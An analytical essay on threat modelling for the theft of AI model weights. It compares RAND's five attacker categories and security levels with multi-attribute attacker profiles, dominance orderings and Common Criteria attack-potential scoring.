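# Attacker capability as a profile of separate attributes, and what it means for securing AI model weights

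## How are attackers ranked for AI weight security today?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns from a very large body of data during training, and they encode what the model can do. They are stored as a file, which runs to terabytes for the largest models, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's restrictions. Developers of the most capable models therefore have to plan for theft, which requires some view of who might attempt it. The usual practice is to rank possible attackers on a single scale, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

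Weights attract thieves because training a model costs far more than running it. According to figures collected by RAND (2024), a non-profit American research organisation, training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief avoids the expense of training and doesn't have to gather the data or do the engineering. The thief still needs some computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the weights.

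A thief can also use a stolen copy without the developer's safeguards. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained that a developer can monitor what its customers ask of a model but can't monitor a copy on somebody else's machines, and that a little further training can remove the refusals the developer trained in. When Rodriguez asked whether the loss matters much if a better model will soon come along, Nevo said it depends on the worry. In a race between countries, a stolen model becomes outdated, although it might still give the thief years of advantage. If the worry is that somebody will use the model to do something terrible, a better model released a few months later doesn't reduce that danger. A developer also can't undo a leak. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the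 most capable models of its time had leaked, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

### Five categories of operation

The scale took its present form in the same RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024). They interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists, senior security staff at AI companies and two specialists in threats from insiders, people with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information. They consulted experts to define five categories of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5. Each definition describes a reference team, and the category covers operations roughly comparable to that team's or weaker.

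| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and prior access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure; no access to the target |
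| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure but no access to the target; for an insider, significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
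| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades; the same kinds of state resources |

At each step down the table, the budget rises by a factor of ten or a hundred, and nearly everything else rises with it, including skill, time and infrastructure. The table has no row for a rich amateur, or for a brilliant person willing to wait five years on almost no money. The budget figures cover only the specific operation. For a state that already owns the tools, that means the marginal cost of using them again, which Nevo and colleagues point out is much lower than the full cost of developing and mounting the attack.

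The categories rank operations, not actors, although their titles sound like kinds of people. RAND offers the titles only as intuitive examples, and the definitions take precedence. A capable hacker group appears under OC2 when it runs an untargeted or low-priority attack, and world-renowned criminal groups appear under OC3 when they put in more effort. The leading cyber states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. The category of a state's attack therefore depends on how much the state wants the particular model.

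Each category has a matching *security level*, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts; at SL2, most professional opportunistic efforts; at SL3, criminal syndicates or insiders; and at SL4, most standard operations by leading institutions. RAND says only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. RAND lists benchmark measures for each level, including all those from the levels below. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach and expected that achieving it would require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed about the upper end. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

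### What the scale leaves out, and why RAND wanted one

Nevo and colleagues write that attackers vary in funding, expertise, workforce size, existing access to the target organisation, and infrastructure, and they acknowledge that combining these factors into a single scale is a simplification. The scale is monotonic, meaning that each category includes the capacities of all the categories before it. This is true by definition and does not come from a sample of attackers in which those with more money also had more access. The definitions also include a few factors beyond these five, such as the time an operation can take and the legal cover a state can provide. They omit how much failure or exposure an attacker will tolerate, although the scoring described below includes it.

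There is still a serious case for tiers. AI companies had begun to publish voluntary policies that tie the strength of their safeguards to how dangerous a model is, often by naming the attackers that the model should be safe from. Such policies need security levels, and defining those levels requires some notion of increasingly capable attackers. RAND also wanted developers and policymakers to have a shared vocabulary. General security frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, have moved away from fixed levels and leave each organisation to define its own requirements. RAND warns that without some common calibration, organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security takes. It accepts this when a company is risking only its own money, but not when a theft would hurt the public.

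They also concede the opposite risk, that a prescriptive framework may draw attention away from an organisation's specific needs and towards a predefined list. They suggest treating the categories as a starting point, so that a reader picks the one that best fits the operation they fear, then adjusts wherever that operation differs from the category's assessed capabilities. This is sensible advice, but it requires the reader to know already which differences matter.

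### The insider in OC3

OC3 breaks the pattern because it combines two kinds of attacker, neither of which is a weaker version of the other. One is a team of ten professional hackers with $1 million and no prior access. The other is an insider with little money and modest skill who may be, for example, a senior member of the research team. RAND explains in a footnote that it groups them because robust defence against either takes similar investment, even though the specific measures only partly overlap. The SL3 benchmark includes both sets of measures.

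Resources and capabilities determine the other four categories, but the defender's costs determine OC3. That is reasonable if the aim is to tell a company what to spend, and a company that implements all of SL3 has covered both attackers, since SL3 includes both sets of measures. But it creates problems for the categories on either side. Taken literally, monotonicity means that every OC4 operation has a senior researcher's access from the first day. An intelligence agency may well be able to recruit such a person, but it still has to do so, and the attempt can fail or be discovered. Below OC3 the problem is more practical, because the threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders entirely, even though RAND itself calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

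### How the experts scored attacks

To connect the categories to actual defences, Nevo and colleagues listed 38 *attack vectors*, distinct methods of getting closer to the weights. These include exploiting software flaws, stealing credentials, bribery, compromising suppliers and armed break-ins. They included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it emerging but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that aren't public.

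The experts then estimated how feasible each vector is for each category, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 percent. Each estimate covers one operation against one target, assumed to be an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily obtaining them. The team showed the experts its tentative scores, collected objections, and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The published scores are rounded and partly qualitative averages, which the team describes as a "center of mass" of opinion.

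Each score combines three conditions: the weakness exists in the target, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to do so given the costs and risks. A low score can therefore mean that the attacker could not carry out the attack or would not. For example, armed break-in gets a 2 for OC4, but a defender can't tell from the score alone whether agencies at that level lack the people for a raid or want to avoid the consequences. If they are only avoiding the consequences, the score could change quickly with the political situation.

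Each score also describes the member of the category most capable of that particular attack. For OC3, that member may be the syndicate on one row and the insider on the next. The OC3 column is therefore a composite, and there may well be no real attacker with all the abilities in it. This makes the column a cautious basis for SL3 but a poor description of any one attacker.

RAND first assigned each measure against a given vector to the lowest security level whose matching category scores above 1 on that vector, so a vector with a chance of 20 percent or less does not by itself call for a measure at that level. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts. The experts agreed closely on purely digital attacks and on OC1 to OC3, but much less on OC4 and OC5 and on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. The average scores are therefore least reliable for the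 abilities that have least to do with hacking skill.

### The claim that one scale can mislead

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reproduces the five categories and the five levels unchanged, including the OC3 footnote. It applies them to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are harder to guard than weights because a person can memorize them. Weights are still more immediately usable, since a stolen technique is of little use to someone who lacks the computing power and talent to apply it. The report lists 44 attack vectors and again scores them from 1 to 5, but its experts gave yes-or-no ratings that the team then converted to the five-point scale. A score in the newer report may therefore reflect how many experts think an attack is feasible more than how likely it is to succeed.

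The participants rated human intelligence threats, and risks from weak personnel practices and processes, as highly feasible for all five categories of attacker, from amateurs upwards, so the ranking barely distinguishes between attackers who use those routes. This finding comes from a group of twenty experts and concerns know-how, so it may not fully apply to weights.

Nobody in this debate denies that attackers differ in several ways, and RAND itself lists them. The stronger, contested claim is that skill, budget, persistence, patience, physical and legal reach, insider access and tolerance for risk vary separately enough that a single rank can mislead a defender about which attackers to worry about and which defenses to buy. On this view, a defender should work from an *attacker profile*, a list with a separate value for each attribute.

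Whether attackers' strengths rise together matters for how a company spends its security budget. RAND warns that further investment against one category of attack does not compensate for gaps in another, so hardening the software does nothing about a bribed engineer. If attackers' strengths do rise together, a company that works up through the levels closes its gaps in a sensible order. If they don't, it can reach SL2, believe it has dealt with the weaker attackers, and lose its weights to an employee with no hacking skill and no budget. Going straight to the top level would avoid the problem, but SL5 was out of reach when RAND drew up the levels, so a developer had to decide which attackers to stop first.

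## What attributes make up an attacker's capability?

A developer choosing which attackers to stop first needs a way to describe them. Seven attributes cover most of what matters for weight theft: skill, budget, persistence, patience, legal and physical reach, insider access and risk tolerance. Specialists who protect power grids, factories and office networks have drawn up similar lists since at least 2005. They disagree about which attributes to include and whether to combine them into a single level.

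### The seven attributes

Skill is the expertise to find a way in and use it. Less skilled attackers depend on tools that other people wrote, while more skilled ones can find a *zero-day*, a software flaw the vendor does not yet know of or has not fixed, and write the code to exploit it. The standards body OASIS (2025) provides a usable scale in STIX 2.1, a common format for exchanging information about attackers. A novice on this scale runs tools without understanding them, an "intermediate" attacker makes small changes to existing toolkits, an "advanced" one writes new tools for flaws that are already public, and an "expert" can also attack flaws that nobody has published.

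Budget is the money an attacker can spend on the operation. It pays for equipment, staff, tools and bribes, and it allows several attempts at once. A dollar figure depends on what it includes, and RAND's limits leave out the cost of tools the attacker already owns. *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007) describes the chip maker Intel's catalogue of people who might harm the company's information systems. The catalogue grades resources by the kind of organisation behind the attacker instead of by money, in six levels from an individual to a government.

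Persistence and patience are separate attributes, though they are easy to confuse. Persistence is the ability to keep trying after failures, and a defender could measure it by the number of failed attempts an attacker makes before giving up or moving to an easier target. Patience is the willingness to invest for a long time before any return, so the natural measure is the time from the first preparations to the earliest payoff. A group that attacks the same company every day for a month and then gives up is persistent but not patient. An agency that places one recruit and waits three years for a promotion is patient, though it may get only one try. *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, grades time in four steps, from "days to weeks" up to "years to decades", and counts all the planning and development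 before the attack itself.

Legal and physical reach is the power to obtain something by legal order, coercion or physical presence. An attacker with this power can get to the weights, or to the people who look after them, without defeating any software. One of Casey's attacker types, the "legal adversary", never breaks the law but takes a company to court and may get its confidential data that way. Reach varies by place, so it is hard to put on a single scale. A developer would probably do better to list what an attacker can demand or do in each country where the developer has staff, data centres or suppliers.

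Insider access is the authorised access that an attacker already holds or controls, and it saves the attacker some or all of the work of breaking in. One could measure it by what the insider can read, copy or change without anyone else's approval. Duggan and colleagues use a slightly different measure, whether the attacker can place a member of its group inside a restricted system, including through blackmail or network intrusion. This doesn't separate the access an attacker has from the access it might get. Casey has the same difficulty with organised criminals, whom he lists as outsiders while noting that they can often get hold of insiders.

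Risk tolerance is the chance of failure, exposure or punishment an attacker will accept for a given gain. A more tolerant attacker may attempt attacks that others with the same means would avoid. Duggan and colleagues roughly measure risk tolerance as part of an attribute they call intensity. At the top level, the attacker accepts any consequence, including the deaths of its own members or of bystanders. At the middle level, it may accept prison but usually not deaths, and at the bottom it accepts neither. This scale fits a person or a small group better than a government, which can't go to prison and worries instead about things like sanctions or retaliation.

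### How four schemes divide attackers

NIST, the US standards institute, uses broader headings in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), where assessors score each attacker on capability, intent and targeting. Capability combines expertise, resources and opportunities. Intent covers what the attacker wants and how much it worries about detection. Targeting covers how narrowly and persistently it pursues one organisation. STIX has separate fields for skill, which it calls sophistication, and resources. The resource levels, listed in *6.2 Attack Resource Level* in the older STIX 2.0 text, come from Casey's library.

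| Attribute | Sandia matrix: Duggan and colleagues | Intel library: Casey | Risk guide: NIST | STIX: OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Technical personnel; cyber and physical knowledge | Skill level, four steps | Part of capability | Sophistication, seven steps |
| Budget | Left out of the levels | Resource level, six steps | Part of capability | Resource level, six steps |
| Persistence | Part of intensity | No separate attribute | Part of targeting | No separate field |
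| Patience | Time, four steps | No separate attribute | Touched on under intent | No separate field |
| Legal and physical reach | Physical knowledge only | Only through attacker types | No separate score | Only through attacker types |
| Insider access | Access, three steps | Internal or external | Part of capability; also a type of attacker | Only through attacker types |
| Risk tolerance | Part of intensity | Legal limits; visibility | Part of intent | No separate field |
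| End result | One of eight levels | A set of types that keep their values | Three separate scores | Separate fields |

None of the four has a scale for legal reach, and only the Sandia matrix has one for time. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency on protecting nuclear sites also lists the characteristics of the adversaries a site must be able to withstand (its "design basis threat").

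Duggan and colleagues deliberately left budget out of their attributes, although analysts had traditionally used funding to define a group's capability. They reasoned that the value of currency fluctuates and that it is hard to say how much capability a given sum will buy. They instead call funding a "multiplier", which can improve an attacker's other attributes without changing the attacker's level. They add that spending can also make a group easier to detect, because buying expertise or access means dealing with outsiders.

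Combining attributes loses information even where the headings look sensible. A senior engineer with access to the weights and no hacking experience has plenty of opportunity but little expertise, and NIST's capability score can't represent that combination. Similarly, the intent score alone doesn't show how much risk an attacker will take. Attackers at its two lowest levels don't care about being detected, those at the next two care increasingly, and those at the highest level care only if exposure would spoil their goal.

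### Keeping the profile or reducing it to a level

Duggan and colleagues reduced their attributes to eight numbered levels so that intelligence agencies, which can't tell a power company everything they know about attackers, could still tell it roughly what it faces without naming anyone. An attacker that matches no level exactly goes into the one with the most similar profile.

Level 1 is the most dangerous, and each level is supposed to be generally more dangerous than the one below it, but at three of the seven steps the lower-ranked attacker is stronger in at least one attribute. Level 3 has high cyber knowledge while level 2 has medium, so a company worried only about hacking should be more concerned about level 3. Level 2 ranks higher because it has more expertise in physical attack and a longer time horizon. Level 5 accepts worse consequences than level 4, which is better at hiding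 and at hacking. Level 7 has more people and more time than level 6.

Duggan and colleagues give conflicting answers on whether attackers' strengths rise together. They define the attributes as having no inherent dependencies, and they report that another Sandia team found them to be mutually independent. That team was studying attacks on cargo shipments with *attack trees*, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into alternative routes and the steps each route needs. But Duggan and colleagues also list several dependencies: attackers with more technical staff will "necessarily" have greater intensity, knowledge and access, a group of only a few people will never have high knowledge, and expert knowledge always brings at least medium access.

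Both claims could be true if "independent" only means that the definitions don't overlap, which is probably all the attack trees needed. But "necessarily" is too strong even for their own matrix, where level 7 has more technical staff than level 6 but less knowledge. The matrix is also based on professional judgement rather than quantitative data, so we can't use it to estimate how often a very small team has expert skill.

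OASIS takes nearly the opposite position and gives sophistication and resources separate fields in STIX, because a highly skilled attacker may have very few resources, while a barely skilled one might have the backing of an organised crime ring. Casey allows for the first kind of attacker but not the second. Each of his resource levels carries a minimum skill, so an individual can be anything from a novice to an expert, but an organisation or a government always has experts. OASIS claims only that well-resourced novices may exist, which is enough to justify a second field but doesn't show that they are common.

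Assessing attackers on every attribute takes time. Casey recalls that Intel's assessors would consider spies with dozens of combinations of money and skill, which added days or weeks to assessments. Intel compromised by using a fixed set of attacker types (22 by his count, although his tables list 21), each with its own values on eight attributes. One project that used this set cut its assessment time by an estimated 30 percent. Casey strongly recommends first identifying the attributes an attacker would need to threaten a particular asset, then looking for the types that have them, because people bring preconceptions to names such as "spy" and overlook less obvious candidates.

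An organisation that wants a single number has to pick a rule for combining the scores. Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart, in *How Do You Assess Your Organization’s Cyber Threat Level?*, describe a method from the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, that uses the same three scores as NIST in very similar words. In their example, an extremist group that wants to disrupt critical infrastructure scores 3 for capability, 5 for intent and 4 for targeting. An organisation that takes the highest score will prepare for a level 5 attacker, and one that takes the lowest will prepare for level 3. Bodeau and colleagues don't prescribe either rule. They ask only that an organisation weight the scores the same way for every attacker it considers. They say the choice reflects the organisation's attitude to risk, so the resulting level depends on the defender as well as the attacker.

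### What "sophistication" mixes together

Public accounts of attacks often call the attacker sophisticated without describing these attributes. Ben Buchanan, who studies cybersecurity and statecraft, argued in *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* (2017) that the word mixes different things.

Skill is hard to separate from money, organisation and state power, even on the OASIS scale, which is meant to record skill alone, separately from resources. The steps up to "expert" describe technical ability. The next step, "innovator", typically means well-funded professionals working in teams, and the last, "strategic", is for state actors who can tamper with products during design, manufacture or delivery. A brilliant person who works alone and finds new flaws therefore has no obvious place above "expert".

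Judging an attacker by the damage can overstate their capability. In 2007, after the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded the websites of Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic. Duggan and colleagues used this as their example of a high-level attacker. They inferred that the attacker had strong secrecy, and at least medium knowledge and access, because the attacks worked against many well-defended sites. But many of the attacks came from ordinary computers, partly because somebody had anonymously posted instructions on Russian-language websites. A large crowd with little skill might have done much of the same damage. Duggan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes a single organisation and would need redoing if several separate groups were involved.

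An attacker can also look weaker than it is. The extremist group described by Bodeau and colleagues picks a target with a reputation for poor security so that it can use old methods and save its limited supply of new ones. A developer that finds a crude intrusion on its network therefore learns only the intruder's minimum skill level.

### Does willingness count as capability?

Risk tolerance is the hardest attribute to classify as part of capability, because it arguably only governs how an attacker uses what it already has. The same doubt applies to patience and, to some extent, to persistence, since a group that stops after three failures may have either run out of money or lost interest.

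Duggan and colleagues count willingness as part of capability. They treat commitment as a sign of capability because it shows how hard an attacker will push to reach its goal, and their time attribute covers the period an attacker is both willing and able to give. This makes sense for a defender. If two groups have the same people, money and tools, but only one will risk long prison sentences, that group can realistically attempt a bribe or a break-in that the other would rule out, so the defender has more to plan for. RAND's feasibility scores also count willingness.

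NIST and Bodeau et al. score an attacker's willingness separately from their capability. I think the best argument for this is that the two change at different speeds.

A government can change its mind about a raid in an afternoon, but it may need years to train a team that can carry one out. RAND's score for armed break-ins hides this difference by combining willingness and ability in one number. A defender who plans against what an attacker could do, regardless of what it currently wants, doesn't have to guess when the attacker will change its mind. The drawback is that the defender spends money protecting against attacks that nobody may ever attempt.

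Willingness can also turn into capability. Bodeau and colleagues describe organisations that assume a determined attacker will eventually acquire whatever skill or resources it lacks, and they encourage this outlook at the higher levels of preparedness. On that view, willingness predicts capability, so it is worth recording even if it doesn't count as capability today.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "intent", which can mean what an attacker wants or how far it will go to get it. Duggan and colleagues exclude motives and goals from their levels but include how far the attacker will go. The companion framework from Sandia National Laboratories (2007) makes discovering intent a separate step. NIST puts both meanings of intent into the same score. Casey's library recorded the attacker's desired outcome, its respect for the law and its wish to stay hidden as separate attributes,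 and Intel's *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (2015) later added motivation.

An attacker's goals help predict which company it will target, but its risk tolerance has more influence on the methods it then uses. That is a good reason to include risk tolerance in a profile, whether or not it counts as a capability. It needs its own entry because a defender who averaged it with skill could give the same rating to a reckless group with modest tools and a cautious agency with excellent ones, even though the group might try an armed break-in and the agency might spend a year looking for a software flaw.

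## When can attackers with several attributes be put in one order?

A defender can rank two attackers without weighting the attributes if one is at least as strong as the other on every attribute. A list of attackers can be put in one order this way only if every pair passes the same test. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much each attribute matters, and a different decision may produce a different order.

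### Dominance and partial orders

Attacker A *dominates* attacker B if A is at least as strong on every attribute and stronger on at least one. Two attackers are *incomparable* if each is stronger than the other on some attribute. A thief with more skill and money than a rival dominates the rival, but a thief with more skill and less money is incomparable to the rival. The idea comes from the study of choices with several competing goals. *Visualising Evolution History in Multi- and Many-Objective Optimisation* (2020) explains that one solution dominates another if it is no worse on any goal and better on at least one.

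Dominance gives a *partial order*, a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. A defender needs little information to use it. For example, they have to know which of two attackers has more money, but not how much more, or whether a lead in money is worth as much as a lead in skill.

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) applies the same idea to ways of attacking a car's electronics. One route dominates another if it demands no more time, expertise, knowledge, access or equipment and can do at least as much damage. If a thief can read a secret key through a debugging port that the manufacturer left open, it makes little sense to start by testing whether an expert could work out the key from the chip's power consumption. The manufacturer should close the port first and then reassess the remaining routes, because the harder one may now be the easiest left. Breier and Hou point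 out that any feasibility rating that never rises as an attack becomes more demanding will rate the dominating route at least as feasible as the other.

The same holds for attackers. If one attacker dominates another, any score that never falls when an attribute rises will rank it at least as high, whatever the weights. Reasonable scoring methods can therefore reverse the order only of incomparable pairs, so it matters how common those pairs are.

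### Four attackers with invented scores

The scores below are invented. They run from 0 to 4, and a 4 for risk tolerance means the attacker accepts the most risk.

| Attribute | Disgruntled engineer | Patient mid-tier group | Criminal syndicate | Leading state service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Budget | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Persistence | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Patience | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
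| Legal and physical reach | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Insider access | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Risk tolerance | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 16 | 16 | 24 |

All six pairs are incomparable. The engineer has the most access but the least skill. The group is more persistent and much more patient than the syndicate, but the syndicate has more money, slightly more reach and a greater appetite for risk. The state service matches or beats both of them on six attributes and fails to dominate them only because it accepts less risk than either.

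The ordering therefore depends heavily on whether the profile should include risk tolerance, the attribute whose place in "capability" is most open to dispute. Without it, the state dominates the group and the syndicate. The engineer is still incomparable with all three because of the engineer's access, and the group and the syndicate are still incomparable with each other. Dominance rules out none of the 24 possible rankings of the four attackers when all seven attributes are included, but leaves only eight when risk tolerance is removed.

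Adding up the scores always produces a ranking (with ties), but the ranking depends on how much each attribute counts. The group and the syndicate tie at 16 when all attributes count equally. With the same scores, the group leads by 20 to 17 if patience counts double, and the syndicate leads by 19 to 18 if budget counts double.

The state's first place is much more stable. The syndicate overtakes the state, by 28 to 27, only when risk tolerance counts four times as much as each other attribute. A defender who only wants to know which of these four attackers is strongest overall can probably trust the total. The engineer's last place is more worrying, because somebody who can already reach the weights may not need much skill or money. Yet the engineer comes first only when access counts sixteen times as much as each other attribute.

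Adding the scores also assumes that each step on a scale is worth the same. Such scores record only an order, so the gap between 0 and 1 in skill could be far smaller than the gap between 3 and 4.

### How often is one attacker stronger on everything?

In a simple probability model, dominance quickly becomes rare as the number of attributes grows. Suppose we pick two attackers, A and B, at random, their attributes are independent of each other, and ties never happen. A has a 1/2 chance of being ahead on any one attribute, so the chance that A is ahead on all *d* attributes is 2^(−d). *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) uses the same figure for random points. B could instead be ahead on everything, so the chance that the pair is comparable is 2 × 2^(−d) = 2^(1−d). For seven attributes, this is 1 in 64, or about 1.6 percent.

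A list of *n* such attackers contains n(n−1)/128 comparable pairs on average, so it needs about twelve attackers before we should expect one such pair. Designers who weigh many goals at once meet the same problem. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) describes dominance as less able to separate options as the number of goals grows.

Independence is an extreme assumption. If skilled attackers also tend to be rich and patient, one attacker will be ahead on everything more often. Suppose instead that each attribute follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) and that every two attributes have the same correlation ρ, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. A's leads over B on the different attributes then have the same correlation ρ. The chance that all *d* leads are positive is a known quantity in statistics, and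 Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, give it as

E[Φ(Z√(ρ/(1−ρ)))^d].

Here Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution, representing the part of A's lead that all the attributes share. Φ gives the chance that a standard normal value falls below a given number. Once we fix Z, the leads on the separate attributes are independent, so we can multiply their chances, which gives the power *d*. E averages the result over Z.

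At ρ = 0.5 the square root equals 1. Φ(Z) is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the average of Φ(Z) raised to the power *d* is 1/(d+1). Doubling this to include the cases where B is stronger gives 2/(d+1), or 25 percent for seven attributes. At ρ = 0.9 the square root equals 3, and calculating the average numerically and doubling it gives about 66 percent for seven attributes.

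| Number of attributes | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 86% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 78% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 25% | 66% |

When the profile has seven attributes, about a third of pairs have no natural order even at a correlation of 0.9. A strong correlation is therefore not enough to justify a single scale.

But these percentages are not facts about real attackers, because the model leaves out too much. It treats two attackers as incomparable even if one is far ahead on six attributes and the other has only a tiny lead on the seventh. Coarser scales produce ties, which make dominance more common: with five equally likely scores per attribute, the figure for seven independent attributes rises from 1.6 to 5.6 percent. The analyst also chooses the number of attributes. Splitting skill into two kinds can only make dominance rarer, even though the attackers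 haven't changed. Only some attributes matter for any given theft. If a route depends only on skill and budget, half of all pairs are comparable on that route even when the two attributes are independent.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. Real attributes won't all share one positive correlation, and some may be negatively correlated, as in the invented example, where the strongest attacker overall is also the most cautious. Defenders also focus on attackers who are strong in some way, so an attacker with little skill gets onto their list only by having something else, such as access. That selection weakens the correlation among the attackers on the list, even if it is high in the whole population. The model shows why the strength of these correlations matters, but it can't be used to estimate them for real attackers.

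### Adding attributes up: the Common Criteria score

When neither of two attackers dominates the other, the obvious way to order them is to add up their attributes. The best-developed method is in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), a handbook for laboratories that test and certify product security. It scores each possible attack by assigning points for what the attack demands, and calls the total the *attack potential*.

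| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day; 1 for up to a week; 2 for a fortnight; 4 for a month; 7 for two; 10 for three; 13 for four; 15 for five; 17 for six; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
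| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

An attack that scores 0 to 9 needs only "Basic" potential. The next bands are "Enhanced-Basic" (10 to 13), "Moderate" (14 to 19), "High" (20 to 24) and "Beyond High" (25 or more). Certification uses these attack scores to make claims about attackers. A product resists attackers of Moderate potential if every attack that works against it scores at least 20.

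The handbook scores an attack on a product that protects computer terminals with a number of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and the digits may not run in sequence. In the worst case the user picks only four digits, which leaves 5,026 possibilities, so an attacker needs about 2,513 guesses on average. The product limits guesses to roughly 60 an hour, so the attack takes about 42 hours. An attack that takes more than a day but less than a week scores 1 point for time. The other four factors add nothing, because a layman could do it with standard equipment and public information, and nobody controls access to the terminals. With a total of 1 point, the product fails at every level.

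Adding the points assumes that strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another. Common Criteria defends this by saying that the factors often "may be substituted for each other in varying degrees". For example, expertise or equipment can save time. That is reasonable, but a sum also fixes how much of one factor makes up for a lack of another. The gap between a layman and an expert is worth six points, the same as the gap between one month and three. This might not matter much for guessing a number, but a layman might never find a new flaw in well-defended software, however long they had.

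Very different attacks can also get the same score. Suppose one needs an expert with specialised equipment who works on their own copy of the product for two months, using public information. It scores 7 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment, a total of 17. Another needs a layman who has moderate access for two weeks and knows something that the developer has told only a few people. It scores 2 for time, 4 for opportunity and 11 for knowledge, also 17. Both are rated Moderate, although the first needs an outside expert and the second needs somebody close to the developer.

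Under this method, strength in one factor can't always make up for weakness in another. If the window of opportunity is too short for the attack, the handbook rates the window "None" and treats the attack as impossible, whatever the other factors are. It gives no points for motivation, because it assumes that a highly motivated attacker will probably acquire the necessary expertise and resources. It also has no separate factor for legal reach or risk tolerance, although the window of opportunity partly reflects the danger of detection. The handbook describes the point values as "not mathematically proven", and evaluators may need to adjust them for different technologies.

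Certification schemes adapt the method of scoring attacks to different kinds of product. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, supports its certification scheme with documents such as *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which interprets the method for one class of hardware. Smart cards have their own version, which scores finding an attack separately from using it. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, a presentation for an industry standards body, O'Donoghue (2026) complains that people apply the smart-card version where it was never meant to be used, because they lack established alternatives. That version gives a lot of weight to factors in physical attacks, such as how many sample devices the attacker needs, and hardly considers attacks in several parts, whereas connected devices mostly face remote attacks.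 Model weights on a company's servers are even less like a smart card, so an AI developer could borrow the scoring method but shouldn't expect the same point values to apply.

Breier and Hou found that the same attack step could get any of the four ratings in a car-industry version of the score. The step uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a car computer while it checks its own software. It scores 27 (very low feasibility) for the first person to develop the attack. For someone repeating a published attack, it scores 11 (high) if they own the vehicle, 15 (medium) if they work in a garage, and 21 (low) if they are a stranger who has to get at the part unnoticed. These differences may well be real, since an owner has more time with the car than a stranger. But a reader who sees only "low" or "high" can't tell which attacker the analyst had in mind.

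Common Criteria also lets whoever writes a product's security requirements set a level for each factor separately instead of using the sum. For example, they can assume attackers who are experts in the technology and have access to specialised equipment. This produces a short attacker profile and is also a way to build tiers.

### Tiers as nested caps

A defender can always build nested levels, even if no two real attackers are comparable. The defender sets a maximum for every attribute at each level and never lowers any maximum from one level to the next. An attacker belongs to the lowest level whose maximums it doesn't exceed. On the invented scale, level 1 could include everyone who scores at most 1 on every attribute, level 2 everyone who scores at most 2, and so on up to level 4.

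These levels form a proper order because anyone within the caps of level 2 is also within those of level 3. The strongest hypothetical attacker in a level is exactly at every cap, and so is at least as strong as everyone else in the level on every attribute. If extra strength never makes an attack harder, a defence that stops this attacker stops the whole level. This holds even if the attributes are uncorrelated, and the defender doesn't have to decide how much weight to give each attribute.

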